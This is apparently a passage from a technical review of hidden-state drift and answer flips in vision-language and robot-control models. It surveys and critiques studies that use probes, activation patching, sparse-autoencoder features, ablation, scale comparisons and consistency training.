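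The direction in which hidden states move may be more informative than the distance. Jung and colleagues compared subtle image changes that flipped a model's answer with others that did not. The hidden states moved about equally far on average, by 15.2 for the flips and 15.6 for the rest, but in different directions. Rosenfeld and colleagues instead found that answer-changing edits moved the activations further. The two studies used different edits and tasks, and many of Jung and colleagues' questions required long reasoning, in which a small difference can grow as the model writes.

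Jung and colleagues tested whether the directions affected answers by changing the hidden states of Gemma-3-12B. They found the eight main directions of movement in cases where the answer had flipped, then partly removed those directions as the model answered new questions. Their score combined the share of flipped answers that returned to the original with the shares of stable answers that stayed the same. On robot scenes with altered exposure, the score was 73.4, compared with 61.5 when the eight directions came from cases where the answer had not flipped. On medical images the gap was much smaller, 70.0 compared with 67.9.

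The movements behind flips therefore share something that other movements partly lack. The team used the directions to repair answers but didn't test how well they would predict a flip. The method also used the margin between the two likeliest next tokens to determine when to apply the change. Applying it only where that margin was small improved the score in all six comparisons, by 1.5 to 9 points.

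### Detecting answers that don't use the image

A third kind of failure is an answer that would have been the same without the image. *Mirage Probes* tests whether this can be detected from hidden states while the image is present. It removes the image and calls the original response mirage-like if the model still gives the same answer in similar words, and non-mirage-like if the model responds that it can't answer or is unsure.

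A probe could do well on such data by learning which topics tend to produce which label. To make this harder, the researchers reworded each question four times and collected pairs of versions with different labels. Each pair has the same image and almost the same question. The table shows the accuracy of linear probes trained on these pairs, alongside that of a simple classifier given only the words of the model's response. Chance accuracy for the probes is 50%.

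| Model and benchmark | Probe on hidden states | Classifier on response text |
|---|---|---|
| Ovis2.5-2B, VQA-RAD | 75.0% | 61.9% |
| Ovis2.5-2B, MMMU-Pro | 65.0% | 57.7% |
| Ovis2.5-2B, MedXpertQA | 68.0% | 66.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B, VQA-RAD | 72.0% | 59.1% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B, MMMU-Pro | 57.8% | 54.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B, MedXpertQA | 57.2% | 45.5% |

The probes beat the text classifier every time, by 1 to 13 points, so they seem to detect something beyond the wording, but not reliably enough to judge a single answer. On a larger set without matched pairs, the text classifier beat the linear hidden-state probe on all three benchmarks for both models, which means much of the signal in that set came from the wording.

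Another probe, which used the difference between the hidden states with and without the image, reached 96% to 97% on VQA-RAD, a set of questions about radiology images. This result is less impressive than it looks because the labels come from comparing the same two runs. When the image is missing, a model that writes "I cannot see an image" will have different hidden states from one that describes a lung, and the states the probe uses come largely from the response itself. Anyone who has both runs can compare the two answers directly.

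The researchers suggest that the signal is strongest on VQA-RAD because models can reach the same answer without the image in two ways. They might guess from the text, or they might build up a false internal picture and answer from that. To separate these, they measured how much the question's text raised the log-probability of the correct answer:

log p(correct answer | question) − log p(correct answer | "What is the answer?")

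For Ovis, the average was 1.20 on MMMU-Pro and 0.30 on MedXpertQA, but −0.41 on VQA-RAD. The wording of the radiology questions gave the model little help, which is consistent with the model having formed a false picture but doesn't show that it did. *Mirage Probes* presents the two routes as a hypothesis and its evidence as correlational.

### When another system reads the hidden state

Even when the answer stays correct and stable, drift could cause failures in other systems that use the same hidden state. For example, a company might train a safety classifier on it, or a robot might use it to choose a movement.

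A movement d that barely affects the margin can still change a classifier's score, because the classifier has its own weights, w_c, and its score changes by w_c · d. In the earlier three-coordinate example, moving from (3, 1, 2) to (3, 1, −4) left the answer at A, but the input to a classifier that used only the third coordinate would have changed from 2 to −4.

Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, studied this kind of failure in text-only models. They trained a simple classifier on a language model's final hidden states, scaled to length 1, to detect toxic comments. To imitate an update to the language model, they added random noise to the states without retraining the classifier. The classifier's AUROC fell from at least 0.85 to about 0.5, but its average confidence fell only from 0.85 to 0.73. Its confidence was above 0.8 in 72% of its errors, so monitoring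 confidence alone could easily have missed the collapse.

The noise was much larger than the paper suggests. Sahoo and colleagues describe noise of size σ = 0.02 as a turn of about one degree. But their formula adds separate noise to each of the state's 896 coordinates, which gives a typical total length of:

σ√d = 0.02 × √896 ≈ 0.6

Here d is the number of coordinates. Adding a random vector of length 0.6 to a state of length 1 turns the state by about 31 degrees. A classifier's failure after a turn that large is much less surprising.

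The study again reports an AUROC near 0.5 after moving every state by the same fixed vector. This result is hard to explain, because such a shift adds almost the same amount to every score and should leave their order, and therefore the AUROC, nearly unchanged. The study is a useful warning that a classifier can stay confident after its inputs have changed, but it gives little evidence of how much real model updates or harmless image edits would degrade a classifier's performance.

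A vision-language-action (VLA) model, usually built from a VLM, turns a camera image and an instruction into robot movements. In *Rephrase Before You Act*, Watts and Cui (2026) found that VLA models don't retain the underlying VLMs' robustness to phrasing. On a simulated kitchen task, the model π0.5 succeeded 100% of the time when told to "switch on the stove" and 2% of the time when told to "switch on the hot plate". On another task, changing "plate" to "dish" lowered its success rate by 56 percentage points. For the related model π0, changing "Pepsi" to "pepsi" raised the success rate by 44 points.

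These failures occurred mostly on tasks the robot had been trained on. Deliberately convoluted instructions lowered π0.5's success from 97% to 47% on tasks from its training, but only from 52% to 48% on other tasks. Watts and Cui take this as a sign that the model uses the instruction only where it was trained to. If it ignores the instruction on other tasks, rewording will not change the robot's behaviour there.

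*Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency* (Li, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tested this more directly by giving robots the wrong instruction. Across three VLA models, rewording reduced success only where success depended on the instruction. For one of them, OpenVLA, it lowered success by 38 points. Choosing the most typical action across several rewordings didn't solve the problem, and lowered success by 16.8 points even when the training instruction was among them. Agreement helps when errors vary, but here the rewordings seem to have shared the same bias.

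Neither of these studies isolates drift as the cause. Turning a VLM into a robot controller changes its weights and adds new parts, and either change could make the controller fragile. The studies also compare success rates without measuring how far the hidden states moved.

*Grounded Semantic Re-Binding for Robust Instruction Generalization in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Yin and Zhang, 2026) comes much closer to isolating it. Yin and Zhang used VLA-Adapter, in which a language model that had changed little since its original training passes its hidden states to a separate action network. The action network had learned ten tasks, each with one standard instruction. When the robot received a reworded instruction, its planned movement was closest to that of the correct task 67.5% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. Information about the task therefore often survived the rewording.

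They then used activation patching. While the robot followed a reworded instruction, they replaced the language model's hidden states with those from the standard wording, just before the action network's last block, and changed nothing else. Success rose from 60% to 96%, and the patch removed 96.8% of the difference in the planned movements. The change in the hidden states therefore caused most of these failures.

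A second test suggested that rewording an instruction shifts the model's hidden states systematically. Yin and Zhang used eight of the tasks to find 32 directions that separated standard instructions from reworded ones, then removed those directions from the hidden states on the other two tasks. The difference between the movements planned under the two wordings fell from 0.436 to 0.228, and the number of successes in 20 trials rose from 11 to 18. Removing 32 random directions instead left the difference almost unchanged, at 0.439.

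The harm here depends as much on how the action network was trained as on the drift. Training on only one wording per task doesn't teach the network to ignore the directions that vary with wording. The same drift might not harm the language model's own readout, which was trained on a far wider range of text. Yin and Zhang didn't check whether the language model would still have described the task correctly, so their result shows how a stable answer could hide a harmful drift but doesn't establish that this happened.

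## Which parts of the model produce the instability?

Yin and Zhang could show that drift made their robot fail because the robot recovered when they replaced the drifted hidden states. Distances and probes only show which internal values change along with the answer, not which ones cause it to change. Many values change when an image shifts, and most of them may have nothing to do with the answer flipping. To find out which ones matter, researchers have to restore them separately and see whether the original answer returns.

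### What patching measures

In activation patching, as *Projective Steering of In Situ-Identified Attention Heads Improves Directional Relation Prediction* (2026) sets it out, the clean run uses the original input, the corrupted run uses an altered one, and the patched run repeats the corrupted one with a chosen value copied from the clean run. If m is the score for the original answer minus the score for the other answer, the effect of the copied value is:

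Recovery = (m_patched − m_corrupted) / (m_clean − m_corrupted)

Suppose m is 1.5 for the original butterflies and −0.5 for the shifted ones. A patch that raises m to 0.3 recovers 40% of the loss and restores the "yes". A patch that raises it only to −0.1 recovers 20%, and the answer stays "no". *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) counts only patches that change the model's top answer. This measure is easier to interpret but misses smaller effects on the margin.

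The result depends on how the researcher corrupts the input. *Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026) adds enough random noise to the image tokens to reduce accuracy to chance, then restores one component at a time. This traces the route that visual information takes through the model. It is less suited to explaining why an answer flips after a two-pixel shift, which leaves nearly all of that information in place. To study such a flip, the corrupted run should use an edited input that flipped the answer.

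A patch can also replace too much of the model's internal state to be informative. In case studies from *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (2026), three VLMs correctly reported an object's unusual colour. Replacing all the hidden states at one layer with those from a normally coloured picture changed the answer to the expected colour. But if the question is the same, the later layers then receive the same input as they would from the normal picture, so the answer has to change. This would happen at any layer, so these cases can't show where the model resolves the conflict between the actual and expected colours.

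### The encoder and the connector

In *Unveiling the Lack of LVLM Robustness to Fundamental Visual Variations*, Fan, Wang and colleagues (2025) examined models part by part to find the source of instability. Their benchmark, V²R-Bench, varies the position, size, orientation and background of objects and arrows across 428,000 images. Many of the 21 models they tested were sensitive to position. For example, Qwen2-VL named an arrow's direction correctly 44% of the time near the edges of the picture and 39% of the time in the middle. Probes on the vision encoder alone showed a similar bias, which suggests that some of the bias starts there.

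The team also compared probes trained on the image features before and after the connector. For LLaVA-1.5, accuracy on the arrows fell from 82.6% to 11.7%, slightly below the 12.5% expected from guessing among eight directions. Accuracy on objects fell from 44.2% to 3.2%. Fan and colleagues conclude that the connector irrecoverably loses information and is the main cause of the instability.

LLaVA-1.5's answers contradict this. The model named the arrow's direction correctly 40% to 51% of the time in the main results, and 15% to 18% in a separate comparison of positions. Its language model receives the image only through the connector, so the direction must still have been in the connector's output, in a form that the probe couldn't read. Qwen2-VL's probe accuracy on objects rose from 44.6% to 65.9% after the connector, although a connector can't add information about the image. Both results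 show the same limitation of a linear probe, which measures how easily one can read a property from the features, and that can change while the information stays the same.

In another test, Fan and colleagues translated the connector's output into words by finding the language model's stored word vectors that best matched each image token. When an object's size or background changed, the words changed considerably. This is fairly direct evidence that the features entering the language model are unstable. However, these features are far from the word vectors, so the best-matching words describe them only crudely, and a change in the words does not necessarily affect the answer.

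The language model may also add instability. The team replaced the pictures with grids of text containing a word such as "dog", surrounded by asterisks or random words. Six language models recognised the word 85% to 100% of the time among asterisks. Among random words, DeepSeek-7B's accuracy fell from 85% to 42%, while Qwen-2's fell only from 99.5% to 97.8%. (A table caption swaps the labels for the two backgrounds, but the appendix makes the order clear.) None of the models gave the word's coordinates correctly more than 5.5% of the time. Some sensitivity to background and position could therefore remain even with perfect vision, though finding a word in a grid of text is a rather different task from finding a dog in a photograph.

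### What reaches the output

Chandhok, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Response Wide Shut?*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion about the connector. They trained linear probes at the encoder, the connector and the output of the language model, and compared them with the model's written answers. These are the accuracies for LLaVA-1.5-7B:

| Task | Encoder probe | Connector probe | Output probe | Written answer |
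|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday objects (Pascal VOC) | 96.8% | 95.8% | 91.1% | 90.2% |
| Dog breeds | 91.9% | 88.7% | 25.9% | 19.9% |
| Bird species | 92.2% | 87.3% | 34.1% | 34.6% |
| Counting one to four objects | 93.0% | 94.0% | 81.0% | 81.0% |
| Left, right, above or below | 50.2% | 51.0% | 61.0% | 63.0% |

The connector lowered accuracy by at most five points on any task. The large losses occurred inside the language model, especially for breeds and species. The output probe reached only 25.9% even though it was trained on labelled dogs like the other probes, so the loss is not just due to the model having to name dogs unaided. Chandhok and colleagues suspect the cause is the data used to train the connector and language model together, since only 0.17% of LLaVA's examples in that stage concerned dog breeds.

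On spatial questions the order reverses, and Chandhok and colleagues attribute this to the encoder losing the arrangement of objects. But the model's written answers were right 63% of the time, and the larger 13B version's 74%, while the encoder probe was right only about 50% of the time, so the encoder must have passed on more information than the probe could detect. The probe used the average of all the image patches, which tends to obscure where objects are.

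Chandhok and colleagues then added noise, blur or snow to the everyday photographs. For LLaVA-1.5, probe accuracy fell by 6.0 points at the encoder and 6.5 at the connector, but the accuracy of the written answers fell by only 2.8 points. The researchers attribute this difference to the poor flow of visual information to the output, which also limits how much the damage affects the answers. If they are right, some of the model's robustness results from this flaw.

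The evidence for this explanation is mixed. In LLaVA-NeXT, a newer model, the accuracy of the written answers fell 6.8 points, nearly as much as the encoder probe's 7.6. In InstructBLIP, the output probe lost more accuracy than the encoder probe (4.5 points against 2.7), although the written answers barely changed. BLIP-2's written answers gained 0.2 points, but only 38% of them were right before corruption, so there was less accuracy to lose. The probes may also have been trained only on clean images. If so, corruption could have made the features different from those the probes were trained on without removing what the language model needed.

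### Attention heads that favour the image or the caption

Hua and colleagues changed values inside the model to see what happened to the answer, which none of these probing experiments did. They did this in their study of mismatched images and captions, where probes had found both in the hidden states. In Qwen2.5-VL, they multiplied the output of one attention head at a time, at the last position of the prompt, by a number between −10 and 10, where 1 leaves the head unchanged. To find influential heads, they used 100 mismatched pairs from Pascal VOC and asked about the image and the caption separately.

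A head in layer 11, called a router head, promoted whichever source the prompt asked about. A head in layer 19 promoted the image regardless of the question, and one in layer 13 promoted the caption. The table shows the model's accuracy with each head amplified tenfold.

| Head amplified | Asked about the image, CIFAR-10 | Asked about the image, Pascal VOC | Asked about the caption, Pascal VOC |
|---|---|---|---|
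| None | 34.5% | 91.7% | 86.0% |
| Router head | 44.5% | 95.2% | 92.3% |
| Image head | 47.5% | 96.3% | 55.0% |
| Caption head | 24.8% | 73.5% | 96.3% |

CIFAR-10 provides the fairest test in the table, because the team chose the heads using Pascal VOC. Changing a single head moved CIFAR-10 accuracy by about 10 to 13 points, a large effect for such a small part of the model. An edit that disturbed such a head could change which source the model answers from while both sources remained readable in its hidden states. Hua and colleagues didn't test whether ordinary edits disturb heads this way, and amplifying a head tenfold probably takes it far outside its normal range.

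The interventions also test the link Hua and colleagues had found between accuracy and how well the hidden states cluster by the requested source. Amplifying a head usually moved the clusters and the accuracy in the same direction. But when the team amplified the router head and asked about captions of bird colours, the clusters followed the captions more closely while accuracy fell by 4.9 points, so clustering alone doesn't determine the answer.

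*Pathological Truth Bias in Vision-Language Models* (2025) also used patching to look for failures to combine text and image. It located them in the middle to late cross-attention layers of models that generate text, and in the pooling and projection parts of encoders like CLIP, which only compare images with captions. So where these failures occur may depend on the kind of model.

### A feature that responds to formal questions

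Sadanandan and Behzadan ran the most direct test of what causes ordinary flips, using reworded questions on one model, MedGemma-4B. For the same X-ray, the model answered "yes" to "Does this X-ray show a pneumothorax?" and "no" to "Is there radiographic evidence of a collapsed lung?"

They collected 158 such flips from the Boston data, 94 from "yes" to "no" and 64 from "no" to "yes". Both answers had to be unambiguous, and a medical language model had to rate the two questions as more than 0.95 similar. For each question they took the hidden state at the last token in layer 17, halfway through the model's 34 layers. A sparse autoencoder converted it into 16,384 features, about 77 of them active at a time. Subtracting the original question's features from the reworded question's showed what had changed:

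Δf = f_reworded − f_original

Feature 3818 was consistently among the features that changed most. In one question about fluid around the lungs, it rose by 268 units from almost zero.

To test what the feature responds to, Sadanandan and Behzadan asked about the same image in different styles. Formal questions gave activations of about 280 to 386, while casual ones mostly stayed below 50. For example, "Is cardiomegaly present?" gave 312 and "Big heart?" gave 23. The word "evidence" alone did not activate the feature strongly, since "Is there radiographic evidence of X?" gave 342 but "Any evidence of X here?" gave only 68. When the feature was active, the model tended to answer "no". On this account, a formal question makes the model need more evidence before it answers "yes".

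The size of the feature's change correlated with the change in the margin (r = 0.71), but that could be a coincidence of style. To test cause, the team removed the feature's change from the reworded question's hidden state, h, and left everything else alone:

h_patched = h_reworded − Δf × d

Here d is the direction in the hidden state that the autoencoder assigns to the feature. This recovered 44.8% of the margin on average (95% confidence interval 40.1% to 49.5%) and restored the original answer in 23 of the 158 cases (15%).

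These two results are compatible because the original answer returns only if the margin crosses zero. In 62 cases the patch recovered more than half of the margin, yet the answer stayed flipped in at least 39 of them. That can happen only if the model preferred its new answer by more than it had preferred the original one. A fair number of these flips therefore went more than slightly past the decision boundary.

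As a control, the team applied the same patch to 158 rewordings that hadn't changed the answer, and the margin moved by just 0.03 logits. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the feature probably changed less in those pairs, so there was less to subtract. A better control would have been to subtract a random vector of the same length in the pairs where the answer did change.

Sadanandan and Behzadan also clamped the feature, setting it to zero for every question without checking whether it had changed. This produced the fall in the flip rate mentioned earlier, from 15.6% to 10.8% (a 31% relative reduction), and lowered accuracy from 78.2% to 76.9%. Over the 4,407 questions tested, about 212 fewer had a flip and about 57 fewer were answered correctly. Clamping a different feature with similar average activation only lowered the flip rate to 15.4%, so the effect doesn't come from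 just disturbing the layer. On the PadChest data from Valencia, clamping feature 3818 lowered the flip rate from 42.4% to 33.8% and accuracy by 1.5 points.

### Which Gemma the model comes from

*PSF-Med* wrongly states that MedGemma-4B is built on Gemma 2, Google's earlier family of language models, and that the autoencoder was trained on Gemma 2. According to the *MedGemma Technical Report* (2025), MedGemma is built on Gemma 3, and the *MedGemma 1.5 Technical Report* (2026) says the same of its successor.

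The autoencoder belongs to a collection called Gemma Scope 2, where the 2 is the collection's own version number. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) describes training these autoencoders on all layers of Gemma 3 models, including the 4B size. The appendix of *PSF-Med* lists the exact autoencoder as Google's *gemma scope 2 4b it*, which is for Gemma 3. The autoencoder therefore matches the model, and the mistake seems to be in the description, not the experiment.

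The autoencoder was also trained on the general-purpose Gemma 3, whereas MedGemma had further medical training. Sadanandan and Behzadan report that the autoencoder misses only 0.54% of the variation in MedGemma's hidden states, which suggests that it transferred well. But if a few very large coordinates account for most of that variation, as they do in some language models, the autoencoder could reconstruct the other coordinates poorly and still have a low overall error.

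### What the feature leaves unexplained

More than half of the average margin change and 85% of the flips remain after the patch. Clamping leaves 69% of the original flip rate. In 43 of the 158 cases, the patch recovered less than a quarter of the margin. Feature 3818 changed by only 82 units on average in those cases, compared with 241 in the cases with high recovery, so something else must have changed the answer.

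Some of the rest comes from other features in the same layer. Patching any one of the five features that changed most, including 3818, lowered the flip rate by 18% to 31%. These reductions add up to more than 100%, so the features' effects must overlap. Some of the instability may also come from outside the patched position, since later layers can still use all the other tokens of the reworded question. Sadanandan and Behzadan patched only one layer, although they also fine-tuned layers 15 to 19 to reduce flips.

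The formality explanation also has exceptions. In one of the paper's own examples, the answer changes in the opposite direction from the one formality would predict. The model answered "no" to "Does this show atelectasis?" and "yes" to the more formal "Is there evidence of lung collapse?" The two questions may not be equivalent, though. Atelectasis is a collapse of lung tissue, but many people would take "lung collapse" to mean a pneumothorax, and the paper itself uses "collapsed lung" that way elsewhere.

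The clamping test used 4,407 questions, but only 3,266 Boston questions passed GPT-5-mini's check for equivalent meaning, so the test must have included questions from outside the checked set. Clamping worked best on changes in how a question frames presence or absence, where the flip rate fell from 28.4% to 17.6%. The check had rejected 93% of rewordings with a negation pattern, so some of the flips that clamping removed may have been reasonable responses to a change in meaning.

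A remedy that needs no access to the model's internals did about two-thirds as well. The team used simple rules to rewrite questions to fit one template, "Is [finding] present in this chest radiograph?", which lowered the flip rate to 12.4%. Adding clamping lowered it to 9.2%. It is surprising that the template didn't do far better, because the model always gives the same answer to the same prompt. If the rules had turned every rewording of a question into the same sentence, there would have been no flips. The remaining flips must come from rewordings that the rules missed or assigned to different findings.

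Feature 3818 concerns the wording of questions, and there is little reason to expect it to explain flips after image edits. Jung and colleagues found flip directions for image edits, but they calibrated them separately for each model, dataset and family of edits, so their results don't point to one general source of instability either.

### Switching off units in the late layers

Ablation tests whether a model's answers hold when parts of the model are disabled. Mann and colleagues set 1,000 randomly chosen units of the 2,048 in PaliGemma's layer 15 to zero, and accuracy on 100 questions fell from 97% to 96%. An answer can therefore stay the same despite far greater internal disruption than a two-pixel shift is likely to cause.

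The readout helps explain why. The margin is a sum of contributions from all the coordinates of the final state, so zeroing a random half of them removes about half of the margin on average. The state also becomes shorter, by a factor of about √2 if its length is spread evenly over the coordinates. Normalisation makes up for this, leaving a margin of:

(m / 2) × √2 ≈ 0.71m

This estimate is only a rough guide for PaliGemma, which has two more layers after the damaged one. But the model's average margin for the correct answer had reached nearly 11 logits by layer 14, so most answers could lose much of this margin without changing. The estimate would fail if a few coordinates accounted for most of the margin and were among those removed.

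Mann and colleagues contrast this resilience with LLaVA-1.5, whose reliability they say is concentrated in a fragile late bottleneck. They zeroed the five units in layer 31 that a probe had found most useful for predicting correctness. Accuracy on 200 questions fell from 54.5% to 52.5%, a net loss of four correct answers, while zeroing five random units changed nothing. On questions about identifying objects, accuracy fell from 100% to 91.7%, which would fit one wrong answer out of 12 or two out of 24. Differences of so few answers are weak evidence about how the model is built.

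The paper also reports conflicting effects of removing single units. According to the text, removing any one of the top five changed accuracy by at most half a point, and the results table shows no change for the most prominent of them. However, a figure caption reports an average effect of 30.1% per unit when nine units were removed one at a time. The caption is probably wrong, since the text and the table agree.

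For Qwen2-VL, zeroing 2,000 of the 3,584 units in layer 25 raised accuracy from 55% to 57%, and skipping one of the layer's two main steps for every token raised it to 60%. Mann and colleagues take this as evidence of robustness. But if these were yes-or-no questions, as on POPE, a model that scores 55% is close to guessing, so damage has little room to lower its accuracy. The same model scored 87.4% on POPE elsewhere in the paper, which makes the low baseline hard to explain. Accuracy also misses changes when as many answers go from wrong to right as from right to wrong, so counting how many of the 100 answers changed would have been a much better test of stability.

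The models are also hard to compare because the team ablated units at different distances from the final layer. In LLaVA the units were in layer 31, the last, so no later layer could compensate for their loss. PaliGemma and Qwen2-VL each had two layers left, and later layers can partly repair the effect of an ablation. The team also never zeroed a random half of a layer in LLaVA, as it did in the other two models, so it isn't known whether LLaVA would have withstood that.

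Masking parts of the image had a clearer effect. When Mann and colleagues masked the 30% of image patches that received the most attention, accuracy fell by 8.2 points for LLaVA and 11.3 for PaliGemma. PaliGemma lost far more accuracy from this masking than from the removal of half the units in a late layer. However, the two tests used different questions, and the paper reports no comparison with masking random patches.

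## Do larger models or consistency training make the inside more stable?

Wani and colleagues tested eight open models from three families on SeedBench. No larger model had a lower item flip rate than the smallest model in its family. If instability came from a lack of capacity, the larger models should have had lower rates.

| Model | Accuracy | Item flip rate, all edits | Trial flip rate, instruction overlays |
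|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 61.7% | 37.6% | 19.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 65.4% | 47.6% | 27.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 65.7% | 39.7% | 19.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 44.1% | 54.7% | 34.3% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-0.5B | 33.0% | 19.9% | 7.6% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 55.9% | 25.5% | 8.7% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 47.0% | 47.1% | 20.3% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 53.0% | 67.1% | 31.6% |

This is fairly good evidence that size alone doesn't make answers more stable. But several of the comparisons are too weak to support Wani and colleagues' stronger claim that larger models have "sharper yet more fragile decision boundaries".

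### Problems with the size comparison

The 32B model's accuracy is 21.6 points below the 8B model's, probably more because of the scoring than because of the model. Wani and colleagues also attribute the gap to the scoring, and say their argument doesn't rely on this result. Their prompt template suggests that they scored the full text of each option, which adds up the log-probabilities of its tokens. An option with one token at 30% would then score −1.2 and beat an option with three tokens at 60% each, which would score −1.5, even though each token in the longer option is more likely. A model that would normally reply with a letter or an explanation might also give all the listed texts low probabilities, so that small differences in wording determine which option scores highest.

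Without the 32B model, the Qwen results on SeedBench show no clear trend. The item flip rate rises by ten points from 2B to 4B, then falls by most of that amount at 8B. On MMMU, the rate is clearly higher for the larger models, at 70.5% for 4B and 61.2% for 8B, compared with 45.3% for 2B.

The smallest LLaVA model had the lowest item flip rate of all eight models, but its accuracy was only 33.0% on questions with four options. A model could get that score by reliably answering 11% of the questions and picking at random on the rest. If the smallest model often picks the same option whatever the picture shows, its answers will seldom flip. The 7B model might then flip more partly because it responds more to the image.

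Counting only the flips away from right answers would make the comparison fairer, but the published counts for Gemma-3 are too unreliable for this. By those counts, the 4B model answered 23.2% of the SeedBench questions correctly, not the 47.0% in the table. On MMMU, the 4B and 12B models each got exactly 214 of 847 questions right, which is about what guessing would give. There was probably an error in how the answers were marked. The flip rates should be unaffected, because they only compare a model's answers with one another.

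Larger models may also flip more because they are better at reading the instructions printed on the image. For Gemma-3, we can exclude these overlays by averaging over only the 21 geometric edits made to each image. The table below shows the results for SeedBench, along with the drift in the free-answer state.

| Measure | Gemma-3-4B | Gemma-3-12B |
|---|---|---|
| Trial flip rate, geometric edits | 10.7% | 16.1% |
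| Trial flip rate, empty boxes | 8.4% | 14.8% |
| Trial flip rate, instruction overlays | 20.3% | 31.6% |
| Drift under shifts (cosine distance) | 0.024 | 0.033 |
| Control drift (cosine distance) | 0.229 | 0.314 |
| Drift under shifts, share of control drift | 10.5% | 10.5% |
| Drift under rotation, share of control drift | 19.7% | 18.2% |
| Drift under instruction overlays, share of control drift | 18.3% | 21.0% |

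Better reading can't explain the whole difference, because the 12B model also flipped more often when the edit contained no text. It explains more of the difference on MMMU, where the flip rate for geometric edits rose only from 8.5% to 10.2%, while the rate for instruction overlays rose from 20.2% to 31.8%. The same calculation gives 7.1% for Qwen3-VL-2B on SeedBench, but Wani and colleagues show the breakdown for the larger Qwen and LLaVA models only in charts.

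### Does drift grow with size?

Wani and colleagues report that hidden states drift further in the larger Gemma model (12B). This is true in raw cosine distance, where drift under shifts is more than a third larger than in the smaller model. But the distance between unrelated images, the control drift, is also more than a third larger. As a share of control drift, the larger model's drift is the same for shifts, slightly smaller for rotation and slightly larger for instruction overlays. These small differences may not mean much, because the 12B drift results come from only 200 images.

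Shifts flipped 9.7% of the 4B model's answers and 14.5% of the 12B model's, although relative drift was equal in the two models. The larger model may have had narrower margins, or its states may have moved more in the directions that affect the answer. Measuring both models' margins would help tell which explanation is right.

Zhao and colleagues' results seem to show a much steeper rise. In their test with one correct and one altered caption, they measured how much further an altered caption moved the hidden state than a reworded one did. This excess displacement was 0.019 for Qwen3-VL-2B, 0.068 for 4B and 0.129 for 8B. The share of items the models got right in both orders hardly changed (83.8%, 80.1% and 83.9%), so the extra movement didn't come with better answers.

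Most of the rise disappears when the excess is scaled to each model. Captions from unrelated images moved the three models' states by 0.041, 0.148 and 0.236, and the excess is 46%, 46% and 55% of those distances. The ratio of the altered caption's displacement to the reworded caption's even falls with size, from 4.0 to about 2. The excess divided by its standard deviation rises from 2.12 to 4.28, then falls to 2.85.

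The choice of layer also affects the trend. Zhao and colleagues measured the 2B model at layer 24 of 28, the 4B model at layer 24 of 36 and the 8B model at layer 32 of 36. At those layers, the displacement for altered captions doubled between 4B and 8B, but the average over the top half of each model rose only from 0.064 to 0.077. They call the result a trend within one model family rather than a scaling law.

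Both studies cover only open models, the largest of which has 12 billion parameters if the 32B result is set aside. Outside researchers can't record the hidden states of closed models, so it is still unknown whether the strongest current models are more stable inside.

### Training for matching answers

Developers can also train a model to be consistent. Sadanandan and Behzadan did this with MedGemma-4B in *Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models*. They showed the model an X-ray with a question and a rewording, and penalised differences between the two sets of probabilities. If P and P′ are the probabilities of "yes" and "no" for the two wordings, the penalty is:

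Consistency loss = ½ [KL(P ‖ P′) + KL(P′ ‖ P)]

With only two answers, this simplifies. Let p and p′ be the two probabilities of "yes", and let g and g′ be the score for "yes" minus the score for "no" under each wording. Then:

Consistency loss = ½ (p − p′)(g − g′)

If rewording moves g from 1 to −1, the loss is 0.46. If it moves g from 8 to 4, the loss is 0.04, although the score moves twice as far. Training therefore mainly affects answers near the boundary between "yes" and "no".

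A model can also bring this loss to zero by giving the same answer to everything. That is what happened when Sadanandan and Behzadan used it alone. Within the first pass through the training data, the model was answering "yes" to every question. They therefore added a second loss, with equal weight, that rewards the correct answer under both wordings:

Accuracy loss = −log p(correct) − log p′(correct)

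They trained on 500 pairs of questions, using LoRA on layers 15 to 19 because the feature they had linked to flips was in layer 17. On 158 new questions from the Boston data, flips fell from 23 (14.6%) to 7 (4.4%), and the average gap between g and g′ fell from 1.63 to 0.33. The number of correct answers fell only from 133 to 130. A shrinking of all the scores can't fully explain the smaller gap, because that alone would have left the flips unchanged.

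The improvement partly carried over to a balanced set of 250 questions about X-rays from PadChest, a Spanish dataset not used in training. The flip rate there fell from 13.6% to 7.8%, and accuracy rose from 66.4% to 69.4%.

Sadanandan and Behzadan treat the smaller gap as a sign of more stable internal representations, but they did not measure drift after training. The hidden state could still drift as far as before in directions that don't affect g. Neither loss directly rewards using the image, either, and similar training left more of MedGemma's answers unchanged when the X-ray was removed.

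They also tried training different layers, and compared the average gap on 355 validation questions:

| Layers trained | Average gap between g and g′ | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.87 | – |
| Early (0 to 10) | 0.26 | 86% |
| Middle (15 to 19) | 0.38 | 80% |
| Late (25 to 33) | 0.70 | 63% |

Changing the early layers gave the best result, although the feature that had suggested the fix was in layer 17, near the middle of the model. Sadanandan and Behzadan suggest that early changes stop differences caused by wording from developing, while later changes have to correct them. This is plausible because a feature in layer 17 can respond to what earlier layers have computed, so the best layer to change may not be the one where the fault becomes visible.

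The comparison is not quite even, however. The paper lists 4.8 million trained parameters for the early layers and 4.4 million for the middle ones, but 11 early layers should have about 9.6 million at the per-layer rate of the other two ranges. The early range may have had about twice the capacity of the middle one. Capacity can't be the whole explanation, because the late layers had 7.9 million parameters and did worst. All three versions removed every flip on the validation questions, so the ranking depends only on the size of the gap.

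### Adjusting the model for each question

In *Test-Time Consistency in Vision Language Models*, Chou, Chandhok and colleagues adjust a model while it is answering, without training data. They collect the model's answers to a question and several reworded or restyled versions of it, then make a few small updates to the model's weights so that the answers agree.

Their first loss compares the probabilities for each pair of versions. For K versions, let p_i be the token probabilities for version i, computed from scores averaged over the whole answer:

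Agreement loss = 2 / (K(K − 1)) × Σ [CE(p_i, p_j) + CE(p_j, p_i)]

The sum runs over all pairs. CE is cross-entropy, which equals the entropy of the first distribution plus the KL divergence between the two. Minimising cross-entropy therefore makes the model more certain as well as more consistent.

The second loss groups similar answers, takes the most common answer in the largest group, ŷ, and trains every version towards it:

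Consensus loss = (1/K) × Σ CE(ŷ, p_k)

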